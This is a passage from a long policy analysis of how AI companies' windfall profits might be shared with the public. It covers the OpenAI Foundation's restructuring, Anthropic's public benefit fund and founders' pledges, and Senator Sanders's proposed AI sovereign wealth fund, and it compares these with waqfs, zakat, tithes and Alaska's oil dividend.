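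The $25 billion commitment is harder to judge because it came without a deadline. Newsday noted in December 2025 that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would pay the money out. At $1 billion a year, paying out the full amount would take 25 years, and some of the $1 billion is going to other causes.

The Foundation's grants so far do not mainly move money from rich people to poor people. In April 2026 it was finalising more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research at six institutions, crypto.news reported. A treatment could help an enormous number of people, but how many poor people benefited would depend on its price. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million to explore uses of AI. They include a legal aid office in California and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable.

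All 163 are in the United States, although the mission is to benefit all of humanity. The Foundation has some projects aimed at other countries, such as AI forecasts for smallholder farmers. Grants that encourage charities to use AI might also bring OpenAI customers, but the recipients are free to use a competitor's product or none.

### A promise with the same people on both sides

OpenAI's nonprofit owned the claim to the excess profits, and its board voted unanimously to exchange that claim for shares and a warrant. OpenAI therefore did not refuse to pay, as a company might under the Windfall Clause. But the same board also controlled the company, which badly wanted the exchange, and the people the money was meant to benefit had no vote.

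This makes the Windfall Clause's separate distributor look less secure, because the distributor could agree to accept less, even though it can sue. The company may easily get such an agreement if it chooses the distributor's board or if the distributor depends on the company's success.

The exchange resembles a mutawalli's swap of one waqf property for another, which needed a judge's approval. Jennings and Bonta filled the judge's role and seem to have taken it seriously. Jennings's review lasted more than a year, and she hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. A judge could send someone to inspect two farms, but to value the nonprofit's old claim, Moelis would have had to estimate the chance that OpenAI would one day be worth $10 trillion. Jennings said that one of her aims was to treat the nonprofit fairly, but she did not state in her announcement how much the claim it gave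 up was worth.

The timing fits the general problem with windfall pledges. In 2019 the cap cost investors almost nothing because a return of 100 times their investment seemed remote. By October 2025, when OpenAI got rid of the cap, the company was worth about $500 billion. Leaving aside the effect of new shares, anyone who had invested when it was worth less than $5 billion had already passed 100 times on paper, so the cap was starting to matter.

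OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that its founders could not have known in 2019 how much computing power would cost, and that a structure nobody could change might have ruined the company and left the nonprofit with nothing. The example of waqfs that kept paying for empty inns is a good reason to allow changes, but a weaker reason to let the board of the company that benefits approve them, even with two attorneys general watching.

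The new terms can also be renegotiated. The warrant cannot pay out until 2040, and changing its terms does not require the 21 days' notice to California that some other decisions do. Either attorney general could still sue if the Foundation's directors gave up the warrant for too little, but would have to find out about the change and persuade a court that the price was too low.

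## Anthropic's public benefit fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic's public benefit fund will belong to Anthropic itself, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, a separate charity that shares most of its directors with OpenAI. Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Including earlier promises by its founders and employees, it expects roughly 20% of its shares to go to the public good. Only a quarter of that would come from the fund, and outsiders would struggle to enforce most of the rest.

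### Five percent, then more if the board chooses

The fund would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approved. They had not yet done so as of 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) calculated that 5% was worth $48.25 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round.

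The fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic says these additions are "at the board's discretion", so even if the company's value tripled, the directors could add nothing and still comply with the plan. The Windfall Clause gives directors no such choice over the part that grows in a windfall, because its rate rises automatically with profit.

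The directors might have a respectable reason to skip it. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, an extra 2% of its shares would be worth $30 billion, and a board short of cash could sell them to investors instead.

| Part of the plan | What Anthropic has committed to | What remains open |
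| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5% | Putting the shares in the fund if stockholders approve | When the fund must spend any of it |
| Further 2% steps | Nothing | Whether the board adds shares, and the baseline |
| Use of the money | No lobbying or political giving with the fund's shares | Recipients, amounts and dates |
| Oversight | Publishing more about governance | Who will run the fund |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to explain within months how the fund would be run and how far the company's value must rise before each addition. Anthropic also planned to release a report on its public benefit work.

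The ban on political spending is the clearest limit, but it covers only the fund's shares, so Anthropic can still lobby with the rest of its money.

### Two ways to count a 50% rise

Suppose the baseline is $965 billion. Each step could be half of that, or $482.5 billion. The fund would then gain 2% when Anthropic was worth about $1.45 trillion, another 2% at $1.93 trillion, and so on. Alternatively, each threshold could be 50% above the last, which would put the second at about $2.17 trillion and the third at $3.26 trillion.

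The table shows the fund's stake on both readings if the board adds shares at every step.

| Anthropic's value | Steps of half the baseline | Steps of 50% on the last step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 trillion | 7% ($105 billion) | 7% ($105 billion) |
| $2 trillion | 9% ($180 billion) | 7% ($140 billion) |
| $5 trillion | 21% ($1.05 trillion) | 13% ($650 billion) |
| $10 trillion | 41% ($4.1 trillion) | 15% ($1.5 trillion) |

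The two readings barely differ at first, but they are $2.6 trillion apart once the company is worth $10 trillion. Anthropic probably meant the second. Under the first reading, the fund's stake would exceed 100% once the company was worth about $24 trillion, so the rule would need a ceiling.

The rule would also need to define "value." According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. That cash alone would raise a $965 billion company's value by about 12%, part of the way to the first step, without making any existing share worth more. OpenAI's warrant avoids this problem because it depends on the share price. A complete rule would also specify whether the fund keeps its extra shares if the company's value later falls.

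### Shares that a company holds in itself

Suppose outside investors hold all 95 shares in a company, and it issues five more to a subsidiary that it wholly owns. The subsidiary now holds 5% of the shares, but the investors still own everything, because their company owns the subsidiary. They lose something only when the subsidiary gives away the five shares, or sells them and gives away the money. Accountants therefore don't count such shares as outstanding.

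So Anthropic's investors give up very little on the day the fund receives its 5%. Their loss and the public's gain depend on how much the fund then pays out. The founder of a waqf lost his shops as soon as the court registered the deed, whereas Anthropic's board could in principle leave the shares in the fund for decades. The board might also be able to close the fund and take the shares back, unless the fund's governing documents prevent that. Anyone who bought Anthropic would also acquire the fund.

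If the fund were a private foundation with $48.25 billion, the usual 5% minimum would require it to pay out about $2.4 billion a year. Pollard and Grantham-Philips note that a limited liability company has no such minimum and does not have to disclose as much. They quote Brian Mittendorf, chair of the accounting department at Ohio State University, as saying the plan "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

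The tax rules give Anthropic some reason to donate the shares. It can claim a deduction only once they reach a public charity, so taxpayers will not subsidise an idle fund. But a deduction covers only part of a gift, and a company that sought only profit would still prefer to keep the shares.

### How 5% becomes 20%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest personal promise. Fortune (2026) reports that they pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, while EconoTimes describes the pledge as 80% of their equity. The difference may be small for now, since most of their wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares, but it would matter if a founder sold the shares and invested the money elsewhere.

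Employees have also promised to donate shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the promised shares were worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match the donations.

Anthropic's total of roughly 20% includes the fund's 5%, which leaves about 15% to come from the founders' pledge, the employees' donations and the match. If the founders together owned 10% of the company, for example, their pledge would cover 8%, and the donations and match would have to supply the other 7%.

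The company can't deliver the whole 20% itself, because some of it would come from the founders' own shares. If a founder changed his mind, the board could not make him donate.

### Who could enforce the promises

A charity owns any shares it has already received. An employee may be able to enforce the match if it is part of an employment contract. The rest of the 20% is much less secure.

American courts have sometimes enforced a written pledge when a particular charity relied on it, for instance by starting work on a building. But the founders' pledge, as Fortune and EconoTimes describe it, is not made to any particular charity. If a founder kept everything, probably no one would have standing to sue.

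The fund has a similar problem, because attorneys general supervise charities, not ordinary subsidiaries. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could negotiate with OpenAI because a nonprofit already had a claim to some of its profits. Anthropic has always been a company, so no charity has a claim on the fund's shares that an official could defend.

Investors could sue if Anthropic misled them about the fund, but they would have to show that they had lost money. Investors are normally better off when a company gives away fewer shares than it promised.

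Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company of this kind can sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $88.91, the closing price on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, which a few charities could afford. However, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its share offering, defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could argue that they were serving this purpose even if they gave away no shares, and Delaware judges usually defer to the decisions of informed and disinterested directors.

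### How billionaires have kept earlier pledges

The best-known precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. The signers, mostly billionaires, promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The organisers call it a moral commitment and say it is not a legal contract.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed the pledge's results in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 original American signers, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. The institute counted 22 signers who had died and judged that eight of them had kept the pledge.

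The institute is critical of billionaires' philanthropy, and its findings are less damning than they first look. Living signers still have time to give, and a fortune can grow faster than a fairly generous person gives it away. Suppose someone with $10 billion earns 10% a year and donates 5% of the fortune at the end of each year. After 15 years they will have given away about $11 billion, more than the original fortune, and still have about $19 billion.

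Whether such a person has kept a promise to give away half depends on which wealth is counted. They have given away more than half of the wealth they had when they signed, but they would have to give several billion dollars more to reach half of everything they have ever had. This problem is extreme for founders whose company might earn a windfall, because most of their wealth may arrive long after they made the promise.

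Buffett has kept giving but changed where the money will go. He has donated tens of billions of dollars in shares, much of it to the Gates Foundation. In 2024 he said the foundation would get nothing more after his death and his children would oversee a new charitable trust with nearly all of his remaining fortune. He had every right to do this, and a charity that had planned around the old arrangement could not have held him to it.

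Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave up that freedom. In 1984 he secretly transferred almost his entire stake in the business to a foundation, which gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. He could not keep the shares' later growth, even if he became less generous, because he had already given them away. Anthropic's founders could do the same with the 80% they have pledged.

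Elon Musk also promised on 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement, to donate some of his shares in SpaceX.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without obviously giving up control. The prospectus describes a single Class F share, owned by a company that the seven founders set up. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no claim on profits. Ordinary investors share the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, hold shares with no vote on these matters.

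If the vote on the fund was an ordinary one held after the offering, the founders could have approved or blocked it by themselves. In that case, stockholder approval was a weaker outside check than it sounds. It would have been a stronger check before the offering, when the Class F share did not exist.

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to help it balance profit with its public purpose. Zinner adds that the trust needs further approval to fill one of its four seats. It can therefore fill only three seats on its own, the same number as the founders can.

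The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. This keeps shareholders from picking the trustees, but it also gives people who might benefit from the fund no say in the choice.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment". As a safeguard for investors, the designers let a large enough majority of stockholders act without the trustees' agreement. The required majority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the company needed a firmer commitment.

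The rules changed again with the offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they could overrule the trust if employees joined them. On his reading, the trust takes over once enough founders have left. If so, the trust will have the most influence after many of the founders who made the pledges have gone, when people who never made them may be running the company.

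### What the trust can do about the fund

The trust's main power over the fund is electing directors to Anthropic's board. If Anthropic's value passed a milestone and the board refused to add 2%, the trustees could remove directors they had elected and appoint others who supported the addition. Since the fund belongs to Anthropic, the board could also influence who ran it and how quickly it spent money.

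Some trustees would be well placed to judge this. Anthropic has suggested the fund might help workers harmed by AI. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, joined the trust in 2026, and Anthropic quotes Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as saying his judgment would help the company respond to AI's effects on workers and economies.

But the trust does not own the fund's shares. Its own special shares give it no claim on Anthropic's profits and no vote on general stockholder matters, so it cannot demand a payment or vote on approving the fund. The directors it elects have to consider Anthropic's shareholders, the people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose; they do not work for the fund's beneficiaries. A director could honestly decide that another $30 billion would serve that purpose better if spent on computing power than on displaced workers.

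Removing directors is also a poor way to settle a dispute over a grant. It could disrupt the whole company, and a drastic power can be hard to use when staff side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Trustees would probably save theirs for something more urgent, such as a dispute over safety. It would be better to give the trust the right to approve the fund's budget, or to force a payment when the board misses a deadline.

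### Flexibility and control

Anthropic chose an LLC so it could switch between different kinds of giving. It says the fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. It has already committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, but thinks the pace of AI progress may call for something bolder.

This is a reasonable argument for an LLC. Suppose AI replaced most translators within two years, and Anthropic wanted to pay each of them $20,000 while they retrained. A conventional American charity can help people in need, but would have trouble paying every displaced translator, including those who were well off. Mittendorf accepts that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not, but says these payments put companies in a "gray area" because it is harder to tell how the public benefits.

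The fund could also do more than Anthropic's existing programmes, which combine public benefit with business. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Claude Corps will pay people to work at nonprofits and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude, its AI model. That could be very useful to a small nonprofit, but it also introduces the nonprofit to Anthropic's product. Anthropic says it keeps work with commercial value inside the company, which suggests it wants the fund for giving that would not make business sense.

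The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more welcoming. He hoped the fund would support existing, effective nonprofits, but warned Anthropic not to assume that success in technology would make it wise about philanthropy.

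Buchanan's worry applies to any rich donor. Marcus's is more specific to this fund's design, and Anthropic's case for flexibility does not fully answer it. An independent trust could own the LLC and still let it pay translators directly, support a hospital the next year and respond to problems nobody foresaw in 2026. Anthropic has reasons to prefer owning the fund itself, since the trust's managers might spend the money badly or sell shares at a time that hurt the company. But those are reasons for keeping control rather than for flexibility, and they would apply just as much if the fund could give only to hospitals.

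## Government stakes in AI companies: sharing by law instead of by pledge

Anthropic's board can decide how much its public benefit fund gives away. A law could take that kind of decision away from a company. In 2026, OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all supported some form of public share in AI companies. OpenAI reportedly offered the US government up to 5% of its shares, while Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI business in the country. As of early December 2026, none of these plans had become law, and no leading AI developer was publicly known to have given the government a stake.

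### OpenAI's paper and its reported offer

OpenAI released its proposal for a public wealth fund on 6 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the argument that wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots" as machines do more of the work. A fund that owned shares on everyone's behalf could pay people who had lost their wages and never had savings to invest.

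The fund would invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, which makes sense because nobody knows where the profits will end up. But OpenAI left open who would provide the initial money. If the government borrowed it and bought shares on the stock market, the AI companies' owners would give up nothing and gain a large new buyer for their shares. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial".

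A more definite offer emerged in the summer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had proposed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to the federal government to start the fund. Sam Altman and White House officials had been discussing a stake for more than a year. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary" and reported that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give a similar share. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

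The offer would be worth very little to each person. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that annually, each American would receive about $6 a year.

### Trump's "partner"

Trump told reporters in June that the American public could become "a partner" in AI companies (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Vice President Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the profits arrive instead of taxing them afterwards. In July Trump hinted at a "contribution" from AI companies but offered few details (Chow, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’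 from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, 2026).

Trump has not settled who would hold the shares or who would benefit. Axios mentions the possibility of putting them in Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A newborn would then get a stake, but a fifty-year-old translator who had lost her job would not, unless Congress opened the accounts to adults.

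The Treasury could also keep the shares, as it has with its stake in the chipmaker Intel. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Intel's stock had roughly quadrupled since the government bought in. Households would get none of that gain unless the government decided to pay it out, and Stan noted in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI firms. By 20 October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported only that Altman had talked to lawmakers in both parties about sharing equity with the public.

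### Half of every large AI business

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robots. Each would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company, so one with 100 shares would issue another 100. Companies like Google would first have to split off their AI businesses within 90 days. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares.

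The Treasury would get half of every class of share. Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second Class F share, and its founders would lose their 50.1% of the general vote.

New share sales could not shrink the public's portion, though they can shrink the OpenAI Foundation's. Whenever a company issued a share to an investor or employee, it would have to give the fund another for free. But this would make raising money expensive, which is a serious problem for companies that keep selling shares to pay for computing power. Buyers would supply all the new cash but get only half of the new shares, so they would pay less per share, and each dollar raised would cost the existing private owners about 50 cents.

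Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would take $350 billion a year, or 5% of the fund's $7 trillion. But Sanders told reporters that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on dividends. Since it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. Companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, so the $1,000 payments could not realistically begin soon.

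His office also argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but families who relied on the payment would still see it shrink.

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

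### Donated shares, required shares and a tax on profits

Sanders's bill would require companies to give up a stake rather than let them choose whether to donate one. Congress could instead tax extreme profits, collecting cash each year from any company that earned more than a set amount. It could do this by writing something like the Windfall Clause's brackets into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers.

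| Question | Donated stake | Required stake (Sanders's bill) | Tax on extreme profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pay? | Companies that volunteer | AI businesses with over $200 million in yearly sales | Companies whose profits pass a legal threshold |
| Can others see the base? | Yes, shares are easy to count | Yes, once officials decide what belongs to the AI business | Partly, since profits depend on accounting choices |
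| Who controls the money? | Not settled | The commission votes the shares and Congress spends the income | Congress |
| Who can take a breach to court? | The government, once a company has signed a binding agreement | The government, but not a citizen who wants a dividend | The tax authority |
| Who can change the rules? | The company before it signs; afterwards, whoever the agreement allows | Congress, by ordinary vote | Congress, by ordinary vote |

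The three would also raise money at different times. Suppose a company earns $2 trillion in a year. A tax at the Windfall Clause's rates would raise $170.8 billion. A 5% stake would raise $100 billion if the company paid out all its profit as dividends, but no cash if it spent the profit on data centres. If the company earned only $100 billion, the tax would raise nothing, while the stake might raise up to $5 billion. So a small stake can raise more than the tax when AI companies are merely successful, but less in a windfall.

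Sanders prefers stock because he considers it "far more valuable" than the companies' profits, according to Thomson Reuters. A share price already reflects profits that investors expect decades from now, so the public would own something valuable immediately. Shares are also harder to hide than profits.

A required stake is backed by a penalty. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to bring the Treasury's holding up to 60%. If the government had a 90% chance of winning in court, the owners would lose 54% of the company on average by refusing, compared with 50% by complying. In the earlier example, by contrast, a company facing the same odds gained by refusing to honour a $500 billion pledge. But the owners would gain by refusing the stake if the government's chances fell below five in six. That might well happen, because they could argue that the government was taking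 their property without compensation.

Pakistan's banks could deduct zakat from savers who did not trust the government. Similarly, the Treasury would not need the company's goodwill once it had the shares, although the public would still have to trust Congress.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public fund since 1982. The state received about $900 million from an auction of oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income, and voters would have to amend the constitution again to change that.

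The constitution does not protect the dividend in this way. A state law sets a formula that gives residents roughly half of the fund's average earnings. But after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 a person to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. They lost in 2017, when the Alaska Supreme Court held that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year and the governor can veto it, whatever the formula requires.

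In 2018 legislators limited what the state could withdraw each year to about 5% of the fund's value. This protects the fund against a spending spree, although a later legislature could change the limit. Politicians still argue every year about how much of the withdrawal should go to dividends rather than to schools and other services. Alaska has no income tax, so the dividend is one of the largest sums they can cut.

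Sanders's bill cites Alaska as a model, but Alaska's record is not entirely encouraging. Its dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, although the fund grew over the period. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much as it did in 2025.

Spending the money on schools is not elite capture, and some poor families may gain more from a good school than from a cheque. But cutting an equal dividend to balance a budget is harsh on poor people, because losing $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 income and only 0.5% of a $200,000 income.

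Defenders of public dividends argue that voters will protect a payment they all receive. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of Alaska voters opposed using the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government. That opposition probably delayed cuts to the dividend, but in 2016 the governor was able to halve it with a veto.

### Protecting a national fund

An American AI fund would start with weaker protection than Alaska's. Congress would create it by ordinary law and could change it the same way. The bill authorises spending up to 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would have to vote for the money annually and decide how much went to people directly. Congress could also order the fund to sell its shares to help cover the budget deficit. Governments have taken over endowments with much older protections, as the Ottoman sultans did with waqfs.

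Putting shares into people's own accounts is a more practical remedy than a constitutional amendment, which would need the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A later government would find it harder to take shares from millions of named owners than to redirect money in the Treasury. Axios notes that Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts".

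One weakness of individual ownership is that poor people may have to sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many quickly sold them for little, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the wealth. The accounts' rules could ban early sales, but then people who urgently need money would have to wait for it.

### An owner that also regulates

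Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether it limits the release of one of the company's models. Suppose that delaying a model would cut the value of an $850 billion company by 10%. A government that owned 5% would lose $4.25 billion, and one that owned half would lose $42.5 billion. This conflict could arise in practice, since Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model only days before Tom's Hardware reported the company's offer.

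Supporters can reply that the government already has such an interest, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a 5% stake would add less than a quarter to that. This answers part of the objection well, but the corporate tax applies to OpenAI and its competitors alike, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Anthropic when awarding a defence contract, for example. Equal stakes in every company would remove most of that bias, though officials might still go easy on the whole industry.

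Sanders thinks ownership would make control stricter. He wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", and his bill would put the commission's representatives on company boards. They could promote worker welfare and public safety even when this reduced profits, and nobody could sue them for it. But the commission would also have to promote the companies' financial solvency. Voters who received $1,000 a year from AI companies might press the commission to choose profits over caution.

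David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had nearly the opposite concern and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). With half of the votes, the commission could block ordinary shareholder decisions at every large American AI company, so it matters a great deal who its members are.

The bill has sensible rules to keep the commission independent. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, have worked for them in the previous two years, or join them for five years after leaving. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and the president could remove members only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

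The weak point is how they would be appointed. The president would choose from lists written by the Senate majority leader for four seats and by the Speaker of the House for three. Sanders's office calls the names bipartisan, but if one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write the lists for all seven seats. They could list friendly independents for the three remaining seats.

### What a donated stake might buy

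A company can also donate a stake in exchange for protection. Ethan Zuckerman argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund may simply shield AI companies from regulation and competition. Waqf founders had a similar bargain with their sultans. An AI company might find it worthwhile to give up a 5% stake to avoid a 50% levy or a strict safety law.

OpenAI's defenders could answer that it asked for other companies to contribute too, and that a company looking only for favours would have kept the arrangement to itself. But a voluntary scheme still puts pressure on companies that stay out. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic was not in talks about donating shares, after earlier disputes with the White House over safety limits on its AI. If officials treated donors better, Anthropic would be at a disadvantage for not donating, and the "donation" would start to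 look like a tax that no law had authorised. A published agreement with the same terms for every company, and no promises about regulation, would reduce this risk.

### The people outside the fund

Sanders bases his case on the idea that AI comes from "the collective knowledge of humanity", but his fund would pay only people in the United States, about 4% of humanity. Dividing the same $350 billion among everyone alive would give each person about $43 a year. That would mean little to most Americans but much more to someone living on $2 a day.

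Supporters reply that Congress can pass a law for Americans now, while nobody can tax AI companies on behalf of the whole world. Other countries can also tax what AI companies earn from their citizens, or buy shares themselves. Norway's oil fund, which Zuckerman describes, has more than $2 trillion and invests in thousands of companies around the world. But Norway built its fund with oil money, and the countries that most need a share of AI profits have much less to invest.

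Congress could set aside part of the American fund for them. A tenth of $350 billion would be $35 billion a year. This share would be the easiest part of the fund to cut in a bad budget year, because its recipients could not vote in American elections.

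## Which safeguards carry over to AI companies

The poor of an English parish had no more say over the tithe than foreigners would have over an American AI fund. The table compares the main schemes on the five questions asked at the start.

| Scheme | Who must pay? | Can others see the base? | Who controls the money? | Who can take a breach to court? | Who can change the rules? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
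| Early zakat | Muslims above the nisab | Crops and herds, but not stored silver | Rulers for crops and herds, mostly owners for the rest | In practice, nobody on behalf of the poor | Jurists, though rulers could switch to other taxes |
| Pakistan's zakat | Savers above the nisab who file no affidavit | Yes, banks record it | The government and local committees | The government | The government and the Supreme Court |
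| Malaysia's zakat | Muslims above the nisab | Salaries, but harvests only partly | State religious bodies | State authorities, which rarely prosecuted farmers | Each state |
| English tithe | Farmers | Yes | The rector, often a monastery and later a layman | The tithe owner, but rarely the poor | Parliament |
| Waqf | Founders who volunteered | Yes, the deed lists the property | The mutawalli, often the founder or a relative | Mostly relatives | Judges, and later governments |
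| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Partly | A separate distributor | The distributor | The company and distributor together |
| OpenAI's profit cap | Investors above their caps | No, most caps were private | The nonprofit's board | Attorneys general | The same board, under the attorneys general's review |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Nobody, since the Foundation already has them | Yes | A board that mostly overlaps with the company's | Attorneys general | The Foundation's board, with notice for some changes |
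| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, for the first 5% | Yes | Anthropic | Probably nobody on behalf of the recipients | Anthropic's board |
| Sanders's bill | Large AI businesses | Mostly | A commission and Congress | The government | Congress |

The schemes are most alike in that poor recipients could not easily go to court for themselves, and the money tended to shift towards people who could. Across the schemes, payment is also more reliable when someone other than the payer can measure the wealth or income it is based on, and most reliable when that person takes the money before the payer has to decide anything.

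The cases offer conflicting lessons about state involvement. Attorneys general won concessions from OpenAI that no private donor could have won, but Ottoman ministries spent waqf income on palaces. The lessons about flexibility also conflict. Waqfs suffered when nobody could change their terms, but changeable terms allowed OpenAI's nonprofit to give up its claim to a windfall. A levy on something easy to count can also fall on the wrong people. Officials could see Kedah's rice, but the people growing it were poor.

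### Give the shares away now

A company can refuse to pay money it has promised, but it can't withhold shares it has already put into an irrevocable trust, because the trustees own them. A waqf protected a school this way, and Chuck Feeney did the same for his foundation.

Danish law shows what "irrevocable" has to include. According to *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024), a foundation's property must be permanently separate from its founder, and nobody outside the foundation may hold property rights in it. The founder cannot even keep a veto over later changes to the foundation's purpose.

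Giving shares is easiest early in a company's life. *England & Wales & Windfalls* explains that, by default, an English company needs a simple majority of shareholders to issue new shares and 75% to set aside existing shareholders' right to buy them first. Founders who still own most of the company can supply those votes themselves. After several funding rounds, they may have to persuade investors who would rather keep the shares.

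The gift can shrink if the company issues more shares. Suppose a trust owns 10 of the 100 shares in a company worth $100 billion. If investors pay $100 billion for another 100 shares, the trust's percentage halves but its holding is still worth $10 billion. If the founders receive those 100 shares for nothing, the holding falls to $5 billion. A deed that protects the trust only against underpriced shares would prevent that loss without making every funding round as expensive as Sanders's bill would.

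A fixed percentage also doesn't rise in a windfall. Five percent of a company worth $10 trillion is $500 billion, which leaves the owners with $9.5 trillion. To take a larger share of extreme profits, the trust needs a second claim that takes effect only when profits reach that level, and someone must be able to enforce it.

### Who sues, and what refusal costs

A deed can name the people who may enforce it. In Denmark, a foundation's beneficiaries normally have no standing to sue its board for damages. Standing belongs to the board itself, the public authority that supervises foundations, and anyone whose special interest the charter spells out. A donor who wants an aid charity to be able to sue can therefore spell out the charity's special interest in the charter. The English tithe supports doing this, because the duty to repair the chancel, which a parish could enforce in court, outlived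 the poor's share by centuries.

A named party may run out of money, lose interest or settle for too little, so it is better to name several. If each of three organisations had a 50% chance of being willing and able to sue, independently of the others, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one was. Their decisions would not be independent if all three relied on the company for donations.

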